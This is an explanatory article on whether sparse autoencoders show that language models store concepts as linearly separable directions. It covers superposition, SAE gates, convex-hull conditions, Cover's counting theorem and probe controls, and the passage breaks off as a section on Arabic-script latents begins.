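# Sparse autoencoders as a test of whether language models separate high-level concepts linearly

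## The hypothesis and how a sparse autoencoder tests it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large learned set. Researchers apply SAEs mostly to language models, hoping that each learned direction will correspond to something people can name, such as a language, a landmark or a kind of programming error. This depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores high-level concepts as directions in the space of its activity. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a threshold on one learned unit could separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. An SAE has to find concepts without labels, which makes it a more demanding test than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

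### What a language model holds at each token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The running list is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in sparse autoencoder experiments, the vector has 768 entries. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

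An activation vector with 768 entries is a point in 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. The dot product of the two vectors measures how far the activation extends along the direction. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form that most SAE work uses. They call a property that the model represents a feature. If several features are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the activation vector is their weighted sum,

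$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. The strengths can depend on the text in any way, however convoluted; only the step from strengths to activation vector has to be linear. One reason to expect this is that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in some curved way would take several layers to read.

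The idea goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier networks learned for single words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. The pattern turned out to be inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test but under 30 per cent in a larger one. The idea also comes from work with linear probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from labelled examples to read a concept from activation vectors. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes have read the place and date of things mentioned in a text, and whether a statement is true.

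The result can depend on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes used to classify discs as black or white from the model's activations were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the categories were "my disc" and "your disc".

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of "linear" in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*: that pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts. They define a concept as anything that can vary by itself, as the language of a text can change while its meaning stays the same. They prove that the three meanings coincide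 under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for the last layer, just before the output matrix. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments find the cleanest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

### Superposition

A model that writes about many subjects seems to need far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied how this could work by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular, is called superposition.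 Large models have much more room for it, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The price is interference. Suppose a probe reads feature $i$ with a vector $b_i$. Its reading is

$$b_i \cdot x = f_i\,(b_i \cdot d_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(b_i \cdot d_j),$$

and the sum on the right is noise from every other feature that happens to be active. If at most $k$ features are active at once, each with strength at most 1, and every unwanted overlap $b_i \cdot d_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon/k$, the noise stays below $\epsilon$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this to bound the space that $m$ features need. Linear reading takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly as $k^2 \log m$. A nonlinear decoder gets by with about $k \log(m/k)$. So an activation vector can be an honest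 sum of feature directions and still be too crowded for a linear probe.

The same equation shows that the vector $b_i$ that reads a feature need not match the vector that stores it. But $b_i$ must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store the other features.

### The encoder, the gate and the decoder

An SAE is meant to undo superposition. The general method, sparse coding, is older than its use on language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 experiment in which Brian Murphy and colleagues recoded word vectors sparsely, which raised the score on a test of human interpretability from 46 to 92 per cent.

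The network has two steps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ has one entry for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. The number of latents, called the width, is far larger than the number of entries in $x$. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. For each latent, the encoder computes a dot product with the encoder direction and adds a bias to get the pre-activation $p$.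 The gate $\sigma$ then determines whether the latent fires.

Three gates are common. ReLU, $\max(0, p)$, keeps positive pre-activations and sets the others to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent and returns $p$ if $p > \theta$ and zero otherwise.

Training minimises a loss with a term for reconstruction and a term for sparsity:

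$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

For ReLU, $S$ is usually the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations. This penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so training makes the activations too small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. They penalise the number of active latents directly. The average of that number over tokens is L0, the standard measure of sparsity. Because the number changes only in whole steps, it has no slope for training to follow, so they estimate the slope of the average loss from the pre-activations close to the threshold. TopK needs no sparsity term, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents.

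Without the pressure towards sparsity, the directions would be arbitrary, because one could mix the latents, mix the decoder directions to compensate, and get exactly the same reconstruction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that penalizing each latent separately removes most of this freedom, though generally not all.

### An example by hand

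Take an activation vector with two entries, $x = (2, -0.25)$, and an SAE with three latents and no biases. Say that latent A stands for French, B for legal text and C for poetry, and that the token comes from a French text that is neither legal nor a poem. Let the encoder and decoder share the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8), C = (−0.8, 0.6).

The pre-activations are

- A: 2 × 1 + (−0.25) × 0 = 2
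- B: 2 × 0.6 + (−0.25) × 0.8 = 1
- C: 2 × (−0.8) + (−0.25) × 0.6 = −1.75

A plain ReLU keeps both A and B active, so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The latent for legal text fires on a text unrelated to law only because its direction overlaps with the French latent's.

| Gate | Activations of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 1, 0 | (2.6, 0.8) | 1.46 |
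| ReLU with an encoder bias of −1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1.06 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.06 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.06 |

A negative bias sets B to zero but also halves the reading for French, whereas a separate threshold removes B and leaves the French reading at full strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU on these grounds.

The encoder could also learn a better direction for B, such as (0, 1.25). Its dot product would be 1 with B's own direction and 0 with A's, and the pre-activation on this token would be −0.31. But its dot product with C's direction would be 0.75, so poems would activate B's latent too. Some overlap always remains with three directions in two dimensions.

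### Three claims

An SAE experiment touches on three claims about a concept, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The *separability claim* is that a linear probe trained with labels can detect the concept, meaning that there is a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for examples that have the concept and negative for the rest. Lee and colleagues make this testable by allowing a stated rate of error and fixing the model, layer, concept and dataset in advance.

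The *sparse-sum claim* is that the activation vector is a sum of a few directions, one of which is dedicated to the concept. Separability does not establish this. Park and colleagues give the example of a training set whose French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on it for one concept could also pick up the correlated one, so its vector would be a blend of the two. A sparse sum does not guarantee separability either, because of the crowding that Garg and colleagues describe.

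The *single-latent claim* is that training an SAE without labels yields one latent that fires on the concept and on little else. This is the strongest claim, because it holds only if the model stores the concept in a suitable form and the SAE finds it.

| Outcome of the experiment | Separability | Sparse sum | Single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent fires on the concept and on little else | Holds on that data | Some support | Holds for that SAE |
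| Several latents together pick out the concept, none does alone | Open until someone trains a probe | Open | Fails for that SAE |
| A probe reads the concept, no latent does | Holds | Open | Fails for that SAE |
| Neither a probe nor a latent reads it | Unsupported at that layer | Open | Fails for that SAE |
| The SAE reconstructs activations well from few latents | No evidence | Support for the sum, none for its parts being concepts | No evidence |

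The top row of the table follows from the equations. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires exactly when a dot product plus a bias exceeds a fixed number, which defines a flat boundary in activation space. If such a latent sorts the examples correctly, a linear classifier can too. Whether a TopK latent fires also depends on the values of the other latents on the same token, so the test has to use its pre-activation. Several latents joined by "or" make a boundary with corners, so their joint success does not show that a single flat boundary could separate the examples.

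Gao and colleagues ran a direct version of the test on 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. For each task, they fitted a classifier to each latent's pre-activation alone and recorded the best latent. The best latents beat the best single entries of the residual stream by a wide margin, and wider SAEs generally did better. Researchers use the labels only to pick the best latent. But with millions of latents to pick from, one may fit a small dataset by luck, so researchers need to check the best latent on new examples.

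The bottom row of the table also needs a caveat. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, as Gao and colleagues note, but nobody would learn anything from it.

A failed search is much weaker evidence about the model than a successful one, because the loss does not reward finding concepts. Suppose a concept adds $a$ times a unit direction to the activation, and nothing else in the dictionary points that way. A latent for it lowers the squared error by $a^2$ and, under a penalty on the number of active latents, adds $\lambda$ to the loss. If $a^2$ is less than $\lambda$, the loss is lower without that latent, even if a probe could read the concept without error. Rare concepts tend to be left out for a similar reason, since a dictionary has a limited number of latents and a direction that is useful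 once in a million tokens reduces the average loss very little.

Training also doesn't fully achieve the objective defined by the loss. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents permanently stopped activating when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7 per cent did in their largest SAE. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with that SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A probe on the original activations can still use information that the reconstruction misses.

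*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) challenges the sparse-sum claim as SAEs implement it. Its premise is that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents were parts of a sum, the phrase "yellow shovel" should keep the latents that are active for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". SAEs behaved this way on artificial data built from known directions. In real language models, adding adjectives switched off more of the noun's latents than fit people's sense of how little the meaning had changed. The cause could be the SAEs or the models, which may well represent a noun differently when an adjective comes before it.

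Nothing described so far tests whether the model uses the concept. Lee and colleagues stress that a probe can show only that information is present, and that later layers may ignore it. To show that the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. The simplest way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what they share. This method ignores weaker activations, which are usually far more numerous and may not share the same pattern.

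In automatic labelling, one language model, the explainer, reads passages and writes a description of the latent. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent fires. In detection scoring, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing it judges whether highlighted words do. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes a typical set-up, in which the explainer sees ten passages that activate the latent and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled 540 latents for about $50. It scored each description on 50 passages that activated the latent, ranging from weakly to strongly, and 50 that did not.

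Such scores need to be compared with a baseline. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions of latents from an untrained, random SAE still scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. It also found that descriptions scored better when the explainer saw passages from the whole range of activation and not just the top. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent that proposes a description, tests it by running code and refines it.

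A label can fit every passage where a unit fires and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scored high because it covers every case in which the unit fires, but the unit doesn't fire on most uses of "stop".

Precision and recall measure these two sides separately, treating the latent as a classifier for the concept in its label. Precision is the share of examples it fires on that have the concept, and recall is the share of examples with the concept that it fires on. As a detector of "stop", the unit above has high precision and low recall. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. AUC uses how strongly the latent fires, not just whether it fires. It is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher value than a random example without it,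 with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages contain the concept, and the latent fires on 60 passages, 57 of them correctly. Precision is 0.95, recall 0.57, F1 0.71 and AUC about 0.78. Somebody who reads only those 60 passages will find the label excellent. The 43 misses are among the 9,940 passages on which the latent does not fire. A random draw of 50 of these contains no misses in about four out of five cases, and the automatic score then looks excellent too. Only a set of passages labelled for the concept beforehand, without regard to the latent, reveals the misses. This is the most serious gap in the usual practice, because the claim that a latent separates a concept also covers the passages on which it does not fire.

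Researchers also study the latent's decoder direction. They multiply it by the model's output matrix to see which next tokens it would make more likely, or compare it with the direction that a probe found. This shows what the latent adds but not when it fires, which depends on the encoder. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the encoder and decoder directions for one feature are almost perpendicular and the readings are still accurate. The two directions have to line up only if both vectors have a length close to one.

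The remaining method is to add the decoder direction to the residual stream, or remove it, and see how the output changes. If a feature's label predicts the change, that supports the label in a way that reading passages cannot. However, Yao and colleagues point out that adding a vector tests a displacement of a particular length, while removing everything along a direction tests the direction alone, and researchers often report both as evidence for the same thing. Adding a large vector may also take the model's activations outside their normal range, where the effect shows what the direction can do rather than what it ordinarily does. Steering also leaves unexamined the passages where the feature is inactive.

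### The "strong" feature hypothesis

In his 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explained that generalising from a few well-labelled latents to the whole model assumes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form is that all or nearly all of the features a network uses are directions, while the weak form is that some or many are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because examples of linear features, however many, don't show how much of the model works in some other way.

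The "strong" feature hypothesis adds the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation. If both assumptions held, a long enough list of latents would describe the model completely, and one could check the model for safety by going through the list. Smith doubts this even where the directions are real. A model might keep a counter for some internal procedure, and the counter would have a clear role in the computation but correspond to nothing in the text. Some of a model's knowledge might also have no direction, much as a chess program can select a move through a long search without storing the reasons anywhere.

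A larger dictionary is not necessarily better. Smith imagines a model with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough dictionary could learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, instead of the six directions the model uses. Each of the nine would have a clear label and fire on exactly the right inputs.

Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong form. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and in others the relation between countries and capitals is linear but the one between companies and their chief executives is not. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it only claims that "some" features are linear, so a feature that isn't linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want the hypothesis stated for one concept at a time, in a named model and layer and on a given set of texts, so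 that it can be shown to be false.

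## Which concepts a single latent can separate

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when the dot product of its encoder direction and the layer's activation vector exceeds a fixed number. It therefore fires on every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Training can turn the boundary by changing the encoder direction and shift it by changing the bias or threshold, but cannot bend it.

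### The convex-hull condition

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set $C$ of its examples. If $D$ is the set of non-examples, they prove that one ReLU latent can fire on all of $C$ and none of $D$ exactly when

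$$\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\operatorname{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

that is, when the two hulls have no point in common. The bar adds the edge of the second hull, which makes a difference only for infinite sets.

A single latent can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the examples does not overlap the convex hull of the non-examples. A latent's pre-activation at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its pre-activations at those points. A latent that fires on every example and no non-example must therefore fire throughout the first hull and stay silent throughout the second, which is impossible if the hulls share a point. If they don't overlap, a flat boundary halfway between their two closest points, at right angles to the line joining those points, separates them. This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to SAEs, so the same condition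 determines whether a linear probe can separate the concept.

A weaker condition is enough if several latents share the work and the concept counts as present only when all of them fire:

$$\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

When a concept is represented by the region where several latents' half-spaces overlap, each latent can exclude a different group of non-examples. Every non-example must lie outside the convex hull of the examples, but averages of non-examples can fall inside it. The overlap contains the convex hull of any points in it, so no number of latents can exclude a non-example that lies inside the hull of the examples while keeping all the examples.

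Both theorems concern latents whose weights someone may choose freely. They leave open whether training finds such latents.

### A concept between two others

Suppose a model stores the temperature of the water mentioned in a text as a single number $x$. Cold water lies between −2 and −1.5, lukewarm water between −0.5 and 0.5, and hot water between 1.5 and 2, with equally many texts of each kind. The convex hull of the non-examples of "lukewarm" runs from −2 to 2 and covers all the examples, so no single latent can isolate the concept. A latent that fires on everything above −1 does as well as any can. It catches all the lukewarm and hot texts, which gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

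Two latents with the pre-activations $x + 1$ and $1 - x$ solve the problem:

| Text | $x$ | First latent | Second latent | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | −2 | silent (−1) | fires (3) | no |
| Lukewarm | 0 | fires (1) | fires (1) | yes |
| Hot | 2 | fires (3) | silent (−1) | no |

Somebody who labels each latent by reading the passages that activate it will call the first "at least lukewarm" and the second "at most lukewarm". Both labels are correct, but neither names the concept that the two latents identify together, which is "lukewarm".

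The opposite concept, "cold or hot", is harder to separate. The convex hull of its texts contains the lukewarm texts, so any set of latents that all fire on every cold or hot text will also all fire on the lukewarm ones. Two latents joined by "or" can separate it, with one firing on cold texts and the other on hot texts.

If the model also stored $x^2$ in a second dimension, the lukewarm texts would score at most 0.25 on it and the others at least 2.25, so one latent could separate them with a threshold of 1. A concept that no flat boundary can isolate in one layer may therefore become separable in a later layer that has computed an additional feature such as $x^2$.

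Combining latents also raises the number of concepts a dictionary could represent. A thousand latents can represent at most a thousand concepts individually, but there are 500,500 ways to choose one or two of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that such counts are an upper limit on the number of concepts. They add that the limit guarantees little, since many combinations may fire on the same inputs or on none.

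### How competition bends the boundary

A TopK latent fires on a token only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so the region where it fires depends on the other latents. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input $x$, $k = 2$, and three latents whose pre-activations are $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. When $x$ is between −1 and 1, both of the others exceed the first latent, so it does not fire. Outside that range, one of them falls below 1 and the first latent fires. In the water example, such a latent would fire on cold and hot texts but not on lukewarm ones, which is the concept that no set of jointly firing ReLU latents can select.

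Competition can also make a latent miss true examples on which other latents score higher. Because a TopK latent's activation depends on its competitors, a perfect F1 does not prove that the concept is linearly separable. The latent's own direction may contribute nothing, as in this example, where the other latents determine the whole boundary.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an SAE's gate fixes the shape of the regions where its latents can fire, so each SAE design isolates concepts of a matching shape and misses the rest.

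| Design | Region on which a latent fires | Concepts that fit | Concepts that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | Those that one flat boundary can cut off | Those with neighbours on all sides |
| TopK | Several pyramid-like pieces | Those that differ in angle and take up equally many dimensions | Those that need more dimensions than $k$ |

The last entry follows from the fixed number of active latents in a TopK SAE. Concepts may differ in how many dimensions they occupy. One direction may be enough for the truth of a statement, while the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, need two. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can activate more latents for concepts with more dimensions, but a TopK SAE activates $k$ latents for every input.

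To test the first mismatch, Hindupur and colleagues generated two-dimensional clouds of points at different distances from the origin. A single flat boundary could separate a distant cloud but not a near one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a distant cloud but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did rather poorly on both, with about equal scores. To test the second mismatch, they used five clouds that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. The TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cloud's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions the cloud filled.

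They also built an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation vector is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both the near and the distant cloud. It also scored 1 on parts of speech in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower.

The argument about shapes is sound, but these tests provide little evidence about how often real concepts have the wrong shape. The clouds were built to defeat particular designs, and the concepts are all mutually exclusive, a restriction that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. A real sentence can be French, angry and about tax law at once. In two dimensions, a cloud near the middle can also easily have neighbours on all sides, whereas in thousands of dimensions there is usually some direction in which no other cloud is in the way.

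### Clusters, photographs and restaurant reviews

Zhang and colleagues compared how well a single latent identifies a concept with how well several do together. For each concept, they ranked the latents by F1, then required the best two to fire together, then the best three, and so on. They began with eight clusters in two dimensions, each with 10,000 points. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. In a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so they show what an SAE can achieve rather than its typical performance.

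The hull condition implies that a cluster on the outside of the group is easy for a single latent to separate, and in some SAEs one latent did separate it perfectly. But in another ReLU SAE the best latent scored only 0.475, while three together scored 0.996. A single latent could have separated the concept, but training had not produced one that did. A poor single-latent score can therefore result from either the geometry of the concept or the dictionary, and a linear probe on the same data is needed to determine which.

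The other experiments used real data. Zhang and colleagues used the vision model DINOv3 to convert photographs from Imagenette, which has ten classes such as tench (a fish) and chain saw, to vectors of 768 numbers. They also took single sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled each with its review's rating of one to five stars, and converted them to vectors of 1,536 numbers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For tench, five ReLU latents together raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star sentences, three latents raised it from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels may partly explain the low Yelp scores. A harmless remark about the parking is labelled one star if the reviewer hated the food, which a latent could not be expected to detect from that sentence alone.

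Of the 15 classes and ratings, 13 got their best ReLU score from several latents. When TopK SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 got their best overall score from a single TopK latent. This seems to support the idea of one latent per concept, but it is weak support for a linear version of that idea, because competition among TopK latents makes their boundaries nonlinear.

The best number of latents to combine rose with L0 (rank correlation 0.76 to 0.82). In a very sparse SAE, each latent tends to cover only part of a concept, so requiring two to fire together loses examples. Latents in a denser SAE are broader, and it takes many of them together to exclude examples outside the concept. Zhang and colleagues combined latents only with "and", but "or" would be more natural when training has split a concept among several narrow latents, so their multi-latent scores may understate how well the SAEs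 can separate concepts.

The photograph and review results come from embedding models, not from the middle layers of a language model. Embedding models are built to turn inputs into vectors that other programs can compare, and their training may favour neatly separated groups. In its one experiment on a language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, the same team found latents that lay near the concept of a word's first letter but rarely matched it.

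### Why a small sample proves little

The hull condition applies to all the inputs a concept covers, but researchers only check a sample. In a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any small sample by label, even if the labels are arbitrary.

A counting theorem associated with the information theorist Thomas Cover makes this exact. Take $p$ points in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, and a boundary with $n$ adjustable numbers. For a latent or a probe, $n$ is the number of dimensions plus one for the bias. Of the $2^p$ ways to divide the points into two classes, a flat boundary can achieve

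$$C(p, n) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding the points one at a time. If a boundary that produces the existing labels can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise, only one label is possible. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point leaves one fewer adjustable number, so the first case occurs for $C(p, n-1)$ of the existing labelings. Hence $C(p+1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

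Dividing by $2^p$ gives the share of labellings that a boundary can achieve. It equals the chance of getting fewer than $n$ heads in $p - 1$ tosses of a fair coin, and it drops steeply near $p = 2n$. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), so $n$ is 2,305:

| Labelled examples | Share of random labellings that a flat boundary can achieve |
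|---|---|
| 2,305 or fewer | 100% |
| 4,400 | 99.9% |
| 4,500 | 95% |
| 4,610 | 50% |
| 4,700 | 9% |
| 4,800 | 0.3% |

With 1,000 labelled sentences, a researcher can therefore find a perfect boundary for any concept, including one whose labels were assigned by coin toss. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also studied how such boundaries classify new points. With random labels and fewer than about $2n$ examples, nearly every new point is ambiguous, because some boundaries that fit the sample put it on one side and some put it on the other. Cover did not account for the tendency of real categories to cluster, which makes learning from small samples possible in practice.

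The assumption of general position also overstates what a linear boundary can separate. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They show that the turning point is then twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the data spans. If the sentences in a test set spanned only 100 of the 2,304 dimensions, a few hundred of them would be enough for a serious test.

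An SAE latent is less exposed to this problem than a probe, because its boundary is set before anyone looks at the labels. If a researcher searches $W$ latents for one that matches coin-toss labels on $p$ examples, the chance of finding a perfect match is at most $W / 2^p$. For 16 million latents, this bound drops below one in a thousand at 34 examples. Chance matches are more likely if the researcher accepts imperfect ones or also searches through combinations of latents.

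The usual safeguard is to score the probe or latent on held-out examples. This detects a boundary that has merely fitted noise, but not one that relies on something other than the concept, if the same shortcut works on the held-out examples.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for one such shortcut. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored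 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, though even the linear probe predicted most of the random labels correctly on sentences it had not seen.

Researchers disagree about what selectivity measures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a high value as a sign that the model encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its method prompts a model instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.48 per cent on random parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had suggested the opposite. If activations encode which word is present, they also contain the information needed for the control task,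 so a control task is best understood as a test for one named shortcut.

Recent work designs controls to test for the shortcut that seems most likely. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every position its own random label, and another shuffles the true labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of about 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

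Another remedy is to measure how few dimensions a separation needs. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the smallest random subspace in which the classes remain linearly separable. This requires no trained classifier and no tuning. Cover's counting theorem implies that separating random labels on $p$ points takes about $p/2$ dimensions, so a concept that is separable in far fewer has structure that chance does not explain.

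### Linear storage without easy reading

Another obstacle affects even concepts that fit the linear hypothesis perfectly. Garg and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a weighted sum of their directions. A feature is linearly accessible if a dot product with some fixed vector recovers its strength to within a set error.

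The bounds given earlier put the cost of linear access to $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active, at about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions, far more than a nonlinear reader needs. Garg and colleagues also prove that linear reading cannot manage with many fewer. It needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions. The proof considers the table of overlaps between every reading vector and every feature direction. With too few dimensions, any sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair that interfere. So many interfering pairs imply that some reading vector picks up noise from at least $2k$ other features, of which at least $k$ push the reading the same way. When those $k$ are active together, the reading is wrong.

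Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound also holds when features are simply on or off and the reader applies a threshold to detect whether a feature is present. They show that it still holds when a bias and a ReLU are added, so it covers the encoder of a ReLU SAE, but not that of a TopK SAE, where each latent's output depends on the others.

These bounds cover the worst combination of active features, which may never occur. With a million features in 2,304 dimensions, the construction behind the upper bound guarantees correct detection only when at most three are active at once. A rough calculation suggests the typical case is less severe. Suppose features have random directions, each active feature has strength 1, and a latent reads one feature along its own direction while 100 others are active. Each of the others adds noise of about 1/√2,304, or 1/48, and together they add about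 √100/48, or 0.21. The reading is about 1 when the feature is present and about 0 when it is absent, give or take 0.21.

The latent's AUC would be above 0.999. But if the feature occurs on one token in 10,000, a threshold of 0.5 produces about 80 false positives for each correct detection. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to about 57 per cent and reduces recall to 83 per cent, for an F1 of 0.68. The linear hypothesis holds exactly for the model in this calculation, but the best possible latent for a rare concept would still look mediocre on a test that used the concept's natural frequency, and nearly perfect on one with equal numbers of examples and non-examples.

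## Arabic script in a one-layer model: latents compared with neurons

Every layer of a transformer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. It multiplies the activation vector from the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the model's neurons. If each neuron responded to a single concept, researchers could identify concepts by looking at individual neurons and would hardly need SAEs.

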